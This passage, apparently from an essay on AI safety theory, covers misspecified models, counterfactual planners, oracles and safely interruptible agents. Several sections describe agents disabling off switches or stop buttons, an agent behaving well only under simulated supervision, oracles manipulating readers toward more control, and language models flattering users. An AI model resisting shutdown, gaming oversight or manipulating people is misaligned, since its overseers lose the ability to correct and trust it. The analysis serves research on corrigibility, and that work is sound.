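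A plan can look good because a few simulated runs of it happened to go well, so some of the bias comes from luck rather than from the model. *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes a planner that runs its top-ranked plan again in the model, also runs the actions its trained policy would otherwise have taken, and compares the average returns. The new runs show when a plan's high returns were due to luck, but not when they were due to a flaw in the model, because the same flaw raises the returns again.

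The same thing happens in chess. When two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* explains that each program aims for positions that its own evaluation rates highly, so the game moves towards positions on which the two evaluations disagree.

### Errors that make no difference

Even a very large error can be harmless, as in the *Dual-Frontier* example. Suppose a courier robot must reach a loading bay, and its model swaps the two doors ahead, so that the left door leads to the east corridor instead of the west one. The predicted next state is certain to be wrong, so the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions is 2, the largest possible. At a discount factor of 0.99, the improved simulation lemma would allow a gap of 99 out of 100, but the actual gap is zero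 because both corridors reach the bay in three rounds.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turns this observation into a standard for learning models. Planning programs often work out values by repeating a *Bellman update*, which takes a provisional value $v$ for every state and improves it by looking one round ahead:

$$v_{\text{new}}(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

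Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they always give the same updates. The robot's false map and a correct one are equivalent as long as $v$ gives both corridors the same value. Grimm argues that an agent with limited memory should use it to get these updates right rather than to describe everything it sees, and that this helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which plays chess and Go with a learned model.

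Most learning systems instead train the model to predict as accurately as possible, then use it to get as much reward as possible. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the mismatch between these two aims and pointed out that better prediction need not lead to better control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research has often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

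The prediction errors that matter can be rare. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three published families of models that predict the screens of 26 Atari games. It replaced single predicted moments with the real ones to find which mistakes changed the predicted score. Those mistakes were concentrated at the moments when the player gains a reward or the game ends. A model can predict nearly every screen well and still mislead a planner by missing one of those moments.

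Value equivalence depends on the agent's goal, so a model error that is harmless under one goal can be harmful under another. If the courier robot's owners ask it to fetch a parcel from the east corridor, it will follow the same false map through the wrong door.

### Recovering a model from what an agent does

How much can an agent get wrong if it has to do well at many different goals? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the answer is very little. They consider an agent that sees the whole state of a finite world with fixed probabilities, where it can get from any state to any other. People can give it goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat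 P$ of every transition probability $P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the agent might be told to try an action 100 times, with its first move committing it to predict either that a certain result will follow at most $k$ times or that it will follow more than $k$ times. If the true probability of that result is 0.6, a good agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch to "at most $k$" at around 60. The switching point reveals the probability without anyone having to look inside the agent.

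For $P=0.6$, goals of 101 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. It is about as accurate for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, if that agent's goals are 1,001 steps long. The theorem doesn't assume any particular agent design, so it also covers agents whose builders never gave them an explicit model. It does not extend to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

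Their experiment suggests that the assumptions are stricter than necessary. They trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the world. But if all states look the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the probabilities, in which case they can't be recovered from it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only low regret on average, but finds that simple one-off bets are then not enough to recover everything the agent must keep track of.

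### What this implies for a counterfactual planner

Richens and colleagues don't discuss agents with deliberately false models, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. It relies on their remark that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model, even if it isn't nearly optimal in the actual world.

Suppose a counterfactual planner pursues any goal its owners type in. To satisfy the theorem's assumptions, assume that pressing the stop button halts production for only one round, and that each round is described only by whether the machine produced anything. The operators press the button with probability 0.6, so a working machine produces with probability 0.4 in the actual world. In the planning model, pressing has no effect, so the probability is 1. The planner is optimal in its planning model, so the procedure would recover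 1. If the planner also did well at every goal in the actual world, the procedure would have to recover a value close to 0.4. The procedure can't recover both values from a single policy, so the planner must do badly at some goals in the actual world.

Suppose a customer offers the planner a choice of two contracts, each requiring the machine to run for ten rounds. The first pays if the machine produces in all ten rounds, and the second pays if it misses at least one. The planner takes the first, which is certain to pay in its model. In the actual world, the first contract pays about once in 10,000 times, and the second pays almost always.

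The planner can still do well at other goals. If its owners want as many units as possible and nobody can block the button, working is the best policy in both the model and the world, so the planner loses nothing by using the false model. The designer wants the planner to do badly at some goals. For example, when the original stop-button agent is told to make sure that it is still running in the third round, it finds no advantage in blocking the button and succeeds four times in ten, although it could have succeeded every time.

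But ordinary tasks can also depend on how often people stop the machine. A planner choosing a delivery date, or deciding whether to order spare units from another factory, will assume that production never halts. The owners could make such decisions themselves using the agent's prediction function, which still contains the true frequency of presses. Richens and colleagues warn that their procedure may underestimate what an agent knows, since it uses only the agent's policy. Someone who tested this planner by its choices alone would conclude that it had never learned how the button affects production, even if its observations included thousands of presses.

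## What does the agent learn when none of its models is true?

A learning agent starts with a set of hypotheses and uses data to choose among them. It can learn from thousands of recorded presses how its operators behave, but only if one of those hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent's model is *misspecified*, and the agent will end up believing something false however long it watches.

### The closest hypothesis wins

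Under Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the stop-button agent first watches another machine with the same operators, who press the button six times in ten. It considers only two hypotheses, that they press three times in ten or nine times in ten, and thinks them equally likely. After 100 runs with 60 presses, the odds in favour of three in ten are

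$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.1}\right)^{40}\approx 150{,}000\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

Both hypotheses are wrong by 0.3, but the agent comes to favor three in ten over nine in ten, because nine in ten makes the 40 runs without a press so improbable. The agent therefore works when it takes over the machine, although blocking the button would have brought 2 units more on average. Further runs only make it more certain of three in ten.

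In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind. As the data accumulate, belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $P$ and a hypothesis $Q$, this is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much worse a hypothesis predicts an average observation than the true distribution does. It is zero only if the two distributions match. In the example, it is about 0.19 for the three-in-ten hypothesis and 0.31 for the nine-in-ten hypothesis, so the odds in favor of three in ten grow by a factor of about $e^{0.12}$ per run.

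A statistician would notice that 60 presses in 100 runs are almost impossible under either hypothesis. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so an agent that relies on it alone won't notice when all of them fit the data badly.

### When actions determine the data

Berk's observer has no influence on what happens. An agent that acts does, and its actions affect which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore weight the divergence by how often the agent takes each action. If it takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$, the distance of hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth is

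$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $Q$ gives the true probabilities of the results of each action and $Q_\theta$ gives those under the hypothesis. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a way of acting $\sigma$ and a belief that support each other. Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

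In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist believes that average sales are $a-b\times\text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true sales figures require $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside the monopolist's ranges.

| Price charged so far | A best-fitting hypothesis | Revenue expected at 2 | Revenue expected at 10 | Price the monopolist now prefers |
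|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | $a=40,\ b=3$ | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always 10 | $a=37,\ b=3.5$ | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 in 35 cases out of 36 | $a=40,\ b=10/3$ | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |

If the monopolist always charged one of the two prices, he would come to believe the other was more profitable. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. He then earns 66.7 on average, as he expects, because his frequent error at the low price exactly offsets his larger but rarer error at the high one. But he earns 1.3 less than he would by always charging 2.

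Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the sets of actions and results are finite. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, which it may never do, it settles on an equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to agents whose actions also change their later situation.

### Beliefs that chase their own data

In *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, Nyarko (1991) studied a monopolist of this kind whose price never settles. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) explains that this happens because the beliefs that best fit the results of each action make another action optimal. In the table, after a long spell at the low price, the high price looks worth 100 to the monopolist. He raises his price, sells 2 units instead of the 10 he expected, and eventually returns to the low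 price.

Whether this happens depends on the direction of the error. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers a monopolist who misjudges how strongly price affects demand and is deciding between a high and a low estimate of overall demand. If he underestimates the effect of price, a high price produces fewer sales than either estimate predicts. This favours the low estimate, which recommends a low price. The low price then produces more sales than predicted, which favours the high estimate and leads him to raise the price again. If he overestimates the effect of price, a high price produces more sales than predicted and a low price produces fewer, so each price can produce evidence that supports keeping it.

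The agent's actions can keep changing while their proportions settle. An example in Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, amounts to a game in which an agent guesses whether a lamp will turn red or green. Three times in four, the lamp turns the colour the agent didn't guess. The agent believes that its guess makes no difference and tries to learn how often the lamp turns red. The more often it guesses red, the more green it sees, so it switches to green and then sees more red. In the long run it guesses each colour half the time, and it keeps expecting to win half its guesses but wins only a quarter. It loses nothing by its choice of colour, since either guess wins a quarter of the time.

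With three actions, even the proportions may never settle. In another of their examples, the proportions circle the only equilibrium without approaching it, and each circuit takes longer than the last because the proportions change more slowly as the record grows. Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies an agent that gives the truth a probability of 0, and includes a case with three actions in which a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge but a sufficiently patient agent's do not.

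### Wrong without ever being contradicted

The guesser keeps getting evidence from the lamp against all its hypotheses. Other agents are wrong about something their own behaviour never tests. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays a higher rate of tax on each extra bit of income but believes the rate is flat. In a simplified version without chance variations in income, the tax on an income of $x$ thousand is $x^2/400$ thousand, and the effort of earning it is as bad for the worker as losing another $x^2/400$ thousand. The best income is 100 thousand, which leaves 50 thousand after tax and effort.

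The worker instead earns about 133 and pays a third of it in tax. That income would be best if every extra pound were also taxed at a third, but the rate on the last pound is two thirds, and the worker ends up with about 44. Each year's tax bill is exactly what the worker predicted, so the worker sees no reason to change income, and only such a change would reveal the mistake.

The formula for $K(\sigma,\theta)$ allows this because actions with probability 0 drop out of the sum. Occasional experiments would put those actions back in, but would correct the error only if some hypothesis fits all the results. For example, a worker who knows only flat rates would see a lower rate at an income of 100 and might attribute it to chance.

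Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models flatter people. A model that confuses approval with accuracy gets approval by agreeing with its users, and that approval supports its belief that agreeing was correct. To find every behaviour that could last, they start with all possible actions and repeatedly remove those that no belief learned from the remaining actions would justify. The explanation treats a language model as a learner with a definite set of hypotheses, which is a strong assumption because developers don't build language models that way.

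### Why an agent inside its world has no true model

Giving the agent more hypotheses may not avoid these problems. Many guarantees for learning agents depend on *realizability*, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This assumption is hard to satisfy for an *embedded* agent, one that is part of the world it has to model.

A machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. A world that contains the machine and one more switch has $2^{n+1}$, so the machine doesn't have enough states to represent each of the world's states differently. It might still store a short statement of the world's laws, but in general it couldn't work out their consequences in full detail, partly because those include its own calculations. Even unlimited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a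 computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

Other agents cause a similar problem. A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above 0. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, estimate that probability from the other's past moves and play the best reply. Each player's moves then depend on the other's past moves, so neither shows heads with a fixed probability, and neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

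Adding learners like Alice to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best way to learn about the larger set may also be outside it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) say in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that finding a general and natural set of strategies that contains its own learner is still an open problem. There has been some progress using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

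### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, which dates from 2020, drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe the whole world. A hypothesis can state what the agent knows and leave the rest open. For each action $x$, it gives a *credal set* $h(x)$, a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. The agent values an action by the worst of them and chooses the action with the best worst case, which is worth

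$$V_h=\max_x\;\min_{P\in h(x)}\;\sum_y P(y)\,r(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward when action $x$ has the result $y$.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. One lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, even in response to what the agent does. The agent pulls the second lever, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. It would keep doing so even after a thousand rounds in which the first lever paid better, since an adversary could have arranged those rounds to lure it into switching.

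Such caution protects the agent's reward, which may not be what its operators want protected. Suppose the three-round agent knows only that its operators press the stop button with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In the worst case, working is worth $30-20\times 0.7=16$ and blocking is worth 20, so the agent blocks the button. It does so even if the true probability is 0.3 and working would have been worth 24.

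An infra-Bayesian agent also learns differently. If it updated each distribution in its set separately and took the worst case again, it might abandon a good plan halfway. Suppose a fair coin lands heads, and the agent can now take a sure 1 or a gamble. In model A the gamble pays 0, and tails would have paid 10. In model B the gamble pays 4, and tails would have paid 0. Before the toss, planning to gamble if the coin lands heads is worth 5 in A and 2 in B, so its worst case is 2. Planning to take the sure 1 is worth 5.5 in A and 0.5 in B, so its worst case is 0.5. After heads, an agent that ignored the tails payoffs would compare the gamble's worst case of 0 with the sure 1 and refuse the gamble. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the 5 that the chance of tails was worth in model A, so it keeps to its plan.

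### What worst-case choice guarantees and costs

Kosoy and Pathak describe the guarantee as a game against an adversary. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows. The agent knows the set of hypotheses but not which one is true. After $T$ rounds its regret is

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

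For a large class of such problems, Kosoy had already found a learner whose total regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, total regret is some constant times 1,000, so the average regret per round is small and keeps shrinking.

The guarantee still requires one hypothesis to be correct in everything it claims, even if it is incomplete. It also holds the agent to a modest standard. If the first lever paid with probability 0.7 in every round and the second with probability 0.4, an agent that kept pulling the second would give up 0.3 per round on average. It would still have no regret by this definition, because it was guaranteed only 0.4 under its hypothesis.

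Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. Their simulations have two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
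|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is how much less reward the agent gets than it would by following the best policy if it knew the true world. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equals the reward lost by choosing the poorer lever 99 times. In mostly risky worlds, it does far better than a Bayesian agent with a very bad prior. It does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but it has the advantage that nobody has to supply that prior.

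The theory covers far more problems than existing agents can handle. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems with several steps, where a hypothesis may predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first learner with both a regret of about $\sqrt T$ and a manageable running time for a special case of Kosoy's problems, in which the rewards and the constraints on average results are linear. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves them in every case. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small problems in which actions have no effect on later rounds, and its regret against the best policy still grows in proportion to time.

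### A false prior or an edited model

All these agents would be better off with the truth, but a designer may want an agent to plan with a falsehood, and learning tends to remove it. Giving the truth a small prior probability only delays this. If the agent that watched the other machine had started with odds of a million to one against three presses in ten, it would have reached even odds after about 116 runs. To make the falsehood last, the designer has to give every hypothesis that contradicts it a probability of exactly 0.

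Suppose the designer of the three-round agent rules out every hypothesis on which pressing the stop button stops the machine. Production still ends after round 1 six times in ten. If the only other explanation the agent can consider is an unreliable power supply, it comes to believe that the supply fails six times in ten. It then values working at 18, as in the true model, and spending round 1 on fitting a backup supply at 20, so it fits one. If the stop button works by cutting the mains, the agent has disabled the button while believing that it does nothing.

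Holtman's interlock agent learns from a true record and leaves the stop mode out only when it builds its planning model. In the record, the agent did nothing after each press and the machine produced nothing. The learning system can therefore attribute the halt to the agent's inaction and learn that the power supply is reliable. In the planning model, working is worth 30 and fitting a backup is worth 20, so the agent works. Further presses do not lead the agent to add the missing stop mode, because it never tests its planning model against the record.

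This protection depends on where the stop takes effect. If the button cuts the power directly, the power cut is part of the environment and the agent learns to predict it, so the designer would have to remove the power cut from the prediction function itself. The false planning model also still influences which actions the agent takes, and therefore what goes into the record.

Like any learning system, Holtman's can be misspecified. He describes a failure in which the agent mispredicts its environment in just the wrong way, so that the best action in its planning model damages an interlock as a side effect. He thinks no technique can provably reduce that risk to zero, so he recommends giving a powerful agent several safety mechanisms and layers of oversight that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

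## How can an agent predict a world that it never observes?

Holtman's interlock agent plans as if it will keep working after someone presses its stop button, so it has to predict what its machine would produce during that work. But the real agent does nothing after a press, so its record contains no examples of such work. Other deliberately false planning models can raise the same problem, because the designer's changes to the model may make the agent plan for situations it has never encountered.

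### What the record has to cover

Suppose the three-round agent has worked in round 1 of 100 runs, and its operators pressed the button after round 1 in 60 of them. Its record contains 300 rounds.

| Button | What the agent did | Rounds in the record | Units per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Worked | 180 | 10 |
| Not pressed | Nothing | 0 | Unknown |
| Pressed | Worked | 0 | Unknown |
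| Pressed | Nothing | 120 | 0 |

At least three rules fit this record perfectly. The machine may produce whenever the agent works, whenever nobody has pressed the button, or only when both conditions hold. If the learning system learns the first rule, working in round 1 is worth 30 in the planning model and blocking the button is worth 20, so the agent works. If it learns the third, the planning model predicts no production after a press, so working is worth only 18 and the agent blocks the button. The safety of the design therefore depends on what the system predicts will happen if the agent works after a press, and the table has no data for that case.

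A record has *coverage* for a planning model if the agent sometimes took each action in every situation where the planner considers it. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$ while it was collecting the record, coverage requires

$$\beta(a\mid s)>0$$

for every pair of situation and action that the planning model uses. Three hundred million rounds collected in the same way would leave the same two rows empty. To fill them, the agent needs either different data or a structural assumption, meaning an assumption about how the world works that lets it apply what it learned in one row to another.

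Occasional random actions would fill the second row. The agent would sometimes do nothing before the button is pressed, see that no units are made, and reject the rule that production depends only on the button. Random actions can't fill the third row, because an agent in stop mode never works. The designer could collect the missing rounds in a simulator with the stop mode switched off, since Holtman allows the record to begin with earlier training. Otherwise the agent must rely on an assumption, such as a preference for the first rule because it is shorter than the third.

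Coverage isn't enough if whoever chose the recorded actions knew something that the record leaves out. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. Say the current pushes a boat 2 metres to the right half the time and otherwise does nothing, and steering left moves the boat 2 metres left. If the skipper steers left exactly when there is a current, the boat always ends up in the middle, and a model trained on this record would predict that steering has no effect. If the skipper had decided by coin toss instead, the boat would have ended up on average 1 metre to the right when going straight and 1 metre to the left when steering left, a difference of 2 metres, which is the true effect of steering.

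### Models that ignore the action

A prediction function can fit every past round without using the action. The lookup table in the earlier discussion of reasonable learning was one example. Holtman describes another, in which the agent learns about its own computer, perhaps by reading its design documents on the internet. The prediction function then includes a model of that computer and uses that model, rather than the action under consideration, to predict how the machine moves.

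Such a function fits the record because the real computer chose every recorded action, but it fails when the planner uses it to compare alternatives. If the modelled computer would work in round 1, the function predicts a round of work even when the planner is considering blocking the button. Every plan then has the same value, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

Random exploration exposes the mistake of predicting from a model of the planner instead of from the action. Suppose that in 5 per cent of 1,000 rounds the agent picks one of two actions by tossing a coin. In about 25 rounds it will do something other than what its planner chose. A function that relies on a model of the planner gets those rounds wrong unless it stores them as exceptions. A function that uses the action needs no exceptions, so a preference for compact functions favours it. Holtman expects a large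 record, random exploration and this preference to be enough together in most cases. But a random action could damage one of the agent's interlocks.

### A question-answering system that plans for no readers

An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still change the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated one that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers read the forecasts. If a company would have made a profit of $b$ without any forecast, publishing a forecast of $o$ changes its profit to

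$$0.7\,b+0.6\,o.$$

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if no forecast were published. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts does best by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The forecast is perfectly accurate, but only because the oracle published it. A more capable oracle might look for answers that manipulate its readers in other ways, such as persuading them to give it more control.

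Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to score the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, and at random, a device hides the answer, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. They call this an *erasure*. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If $E$ is the erasure, $I_E$ is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the quantity in question, a suitable reward is

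$$R=-I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the average value of $F$ when nobody sees the answer. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing $F$, because a hidden answer has no influence. The oracle also gains no reward by persuading readers to release it, provided that it can't manipulate the scoring device.

For the company in the example, this *counterfactual oracle* forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the forecast. In the simulation, a small neural network learned only from erasures. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For the most profitable company, it would forecast 25 and the actual profit would be 32.5. Readers have to treat the forecast as a description of what would happen if they had not received it. This is often what they want from a warning. A flood forecast, for example, is useful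 if it leads people to build a barrier in time, even though the barrier makes the forecast false.

The erasures give the oracle coverage, but if the device hides one answer in a hundred, people will lose some answers that they badly need. The quantity that the oracle predicts must also become known after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. The erasures must also be random, for the same reason that the checks in the wristband example had to be. If the device hid answers only during power cuts, the oracle would forecast profits for days with power cuts.

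In Holtman's version, people can read every answer. The oracle acts by displaying text on a screen, but in its planning model the readers always see a blank screen. It compares each possible answer with the future that follows the blank screen, and displays the closest match on the real screen. If it predicts that future correctly, its forecast for the company is again 6.

But a blank screen never occurs naturally in this oracle's record. Holtman suggests two ways around this. The first is to show blank screens at random as a form of exploration, which reintroduces Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures. The second is to use occasions when people asked about something else. If today's question is about a bakery, a past answer about a shipping company gave its readers no more information about the bakery than a blank screen would have, so the oracle can use what happened to the bakery after that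 answer.

The second method makes up for the missing data by assuming that an answer to another question affects the bakery no more than a blank screen does. This seems reasonable if the other question is about a shipping company. It would fail if the question were about a rival bakery and a high forecast for the rival drew customers away.

### Asking a second oracle

Both versions have trouble if readers who get no answer turn to another oracle. Suppose the first oracle's readers see a blank screen and consult a second oracle, which forecasts a profit of 6. The company then makes 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is 7.8 instead of 6. That is the correct profit when nobody reads the first oracle's answer, but people wanted to know the profit without any forecast.

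The problem becomes worse if each oracle serves as the other's backup. When one is silent, people read the other, so their best answers $o_1$ and $o_2$ satisfy

$$o_1=4.2+0.6\,o_2,\qquad o_2=4.2+0.6\,o_1.$$

The only solution is 10.5 for both, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent. (The calculation ignores the rare occasions when both are silent.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. In Holtman's version, the planning model contains predictions of how readers would react to a blank screen, although no real reader ever sees one. If people routinely look elsewhere for an answer when a system fails to give one, an accurate learning system will predict that these readers do the same. The designer could also remove the second oracle from the planning model, but that would add another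 situation that the record may not cover.

### Learners that act as if nobody interferes

Some learning algorithms come to ignore interference without a designer editing a planning model. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of its task, trying to fetch a box has an expected reward of only 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors. Its owners want it to learn the task as if the interruptions would never happen again.

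Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with someone else's, while the environment responds to actions in the same way as before. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if there were no interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each situation. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, they move the estimate towards

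$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{or}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning uses the left-hand formula and Sarsa uses the right-hand one, where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. If a person interrupts the agent in $s'$, the interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate of the actions that lead there but doesn't change Q-learning's.

An example from one of their proofs shows the effect on behaviour. An agent can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per round, or use a second room as well and earn 1 per round. In the second room, people may interrupt it by forcing it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always staying in the first room is worth 1.8. Using both rooms is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second room. An agent that maximises the reward it actually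 receives then stays in the first room, where nobody can interrupt it. A Q-learner that has tried every action in each room often enough still prefers to use both rooms.

"Often enough" is again a coverage requirement. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment where the agent can get from any situation to any other, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation. If people stopped it every time it approached a certain place, it would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions sometimes fail, and make failures rarer as the agent gains experience. Under one schedule that meets their conditions, a press of the stop button fails one time in ten on the agent's hundredth visit to a situation and one time in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Such failures would be hard to accept in a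 button meant to prevent irreversible accidents.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect, including supervisors, safety filters and physical damage. The paper represents such a process by a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in situation $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. An ordinary decision problem is the special case in which the action the policy chooses always takes effect.

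When a supervisor can override the agent's actions, there are two ways to define Sarsa's next action. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the agent's policy selects, and *empirical Sarsa* uses the one that takes place. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa both converge to the values of the unmodified problem if every action takes place infinitely often in every situation. The agent's random exploration may not achieve this, because the supervisor can override the random actions too. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution, but it converges to values that account for future modifications if a stable solution exists and the same coverage condition holds.

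They tested these algorithms and an *evolution strategy* in two small grid worlds. The evolution strategy varies whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. In the first world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky on the way, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random.

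| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds. Those that ignored the supervisor also ignored the effects of the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky also disabled the switch. In another experiment, the supervisor tested policies in simulation, and the evolution strategy learned to behave well only in the simulation.

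A designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it selected while drunk instead of the random one that took place, its stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the agent should record the action that took place. Treating a modification as part of the environment works only when the modification depends on just the situation and the selected action, so it can't represent a supervisor who reacts to the agent's whole policy.

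Ignoring interference has a drawback, as it did for Holtman's agents. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same kind of problem with causal graphs, notes that an agent that ignores what it knows about possible overrides generally acts suboptimally. If it keeps raining half the time, the warehouse robot still goes outside and gets 0.5 on average, when it could get 0.6 by sorting boxes.

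### What would have happened this time

Even a record with perfect coverage doesn't show what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action. Suppose a machine fails on half of all days under either of two settings, and people choose the setting each morning by tossing a coin. The same days might be bad under both settings, or each day might be bad under exactly one. The records will look the same either way because nobody ever sees both settings on one day. But if the machine fails today, the other setting would also have failed if the same days are bad under both, and would have worked if each day is bad under exactly one. *Counterfactual World Models* proves in general that data of this sort can't settle such questions, however much there is and however powerful the model.

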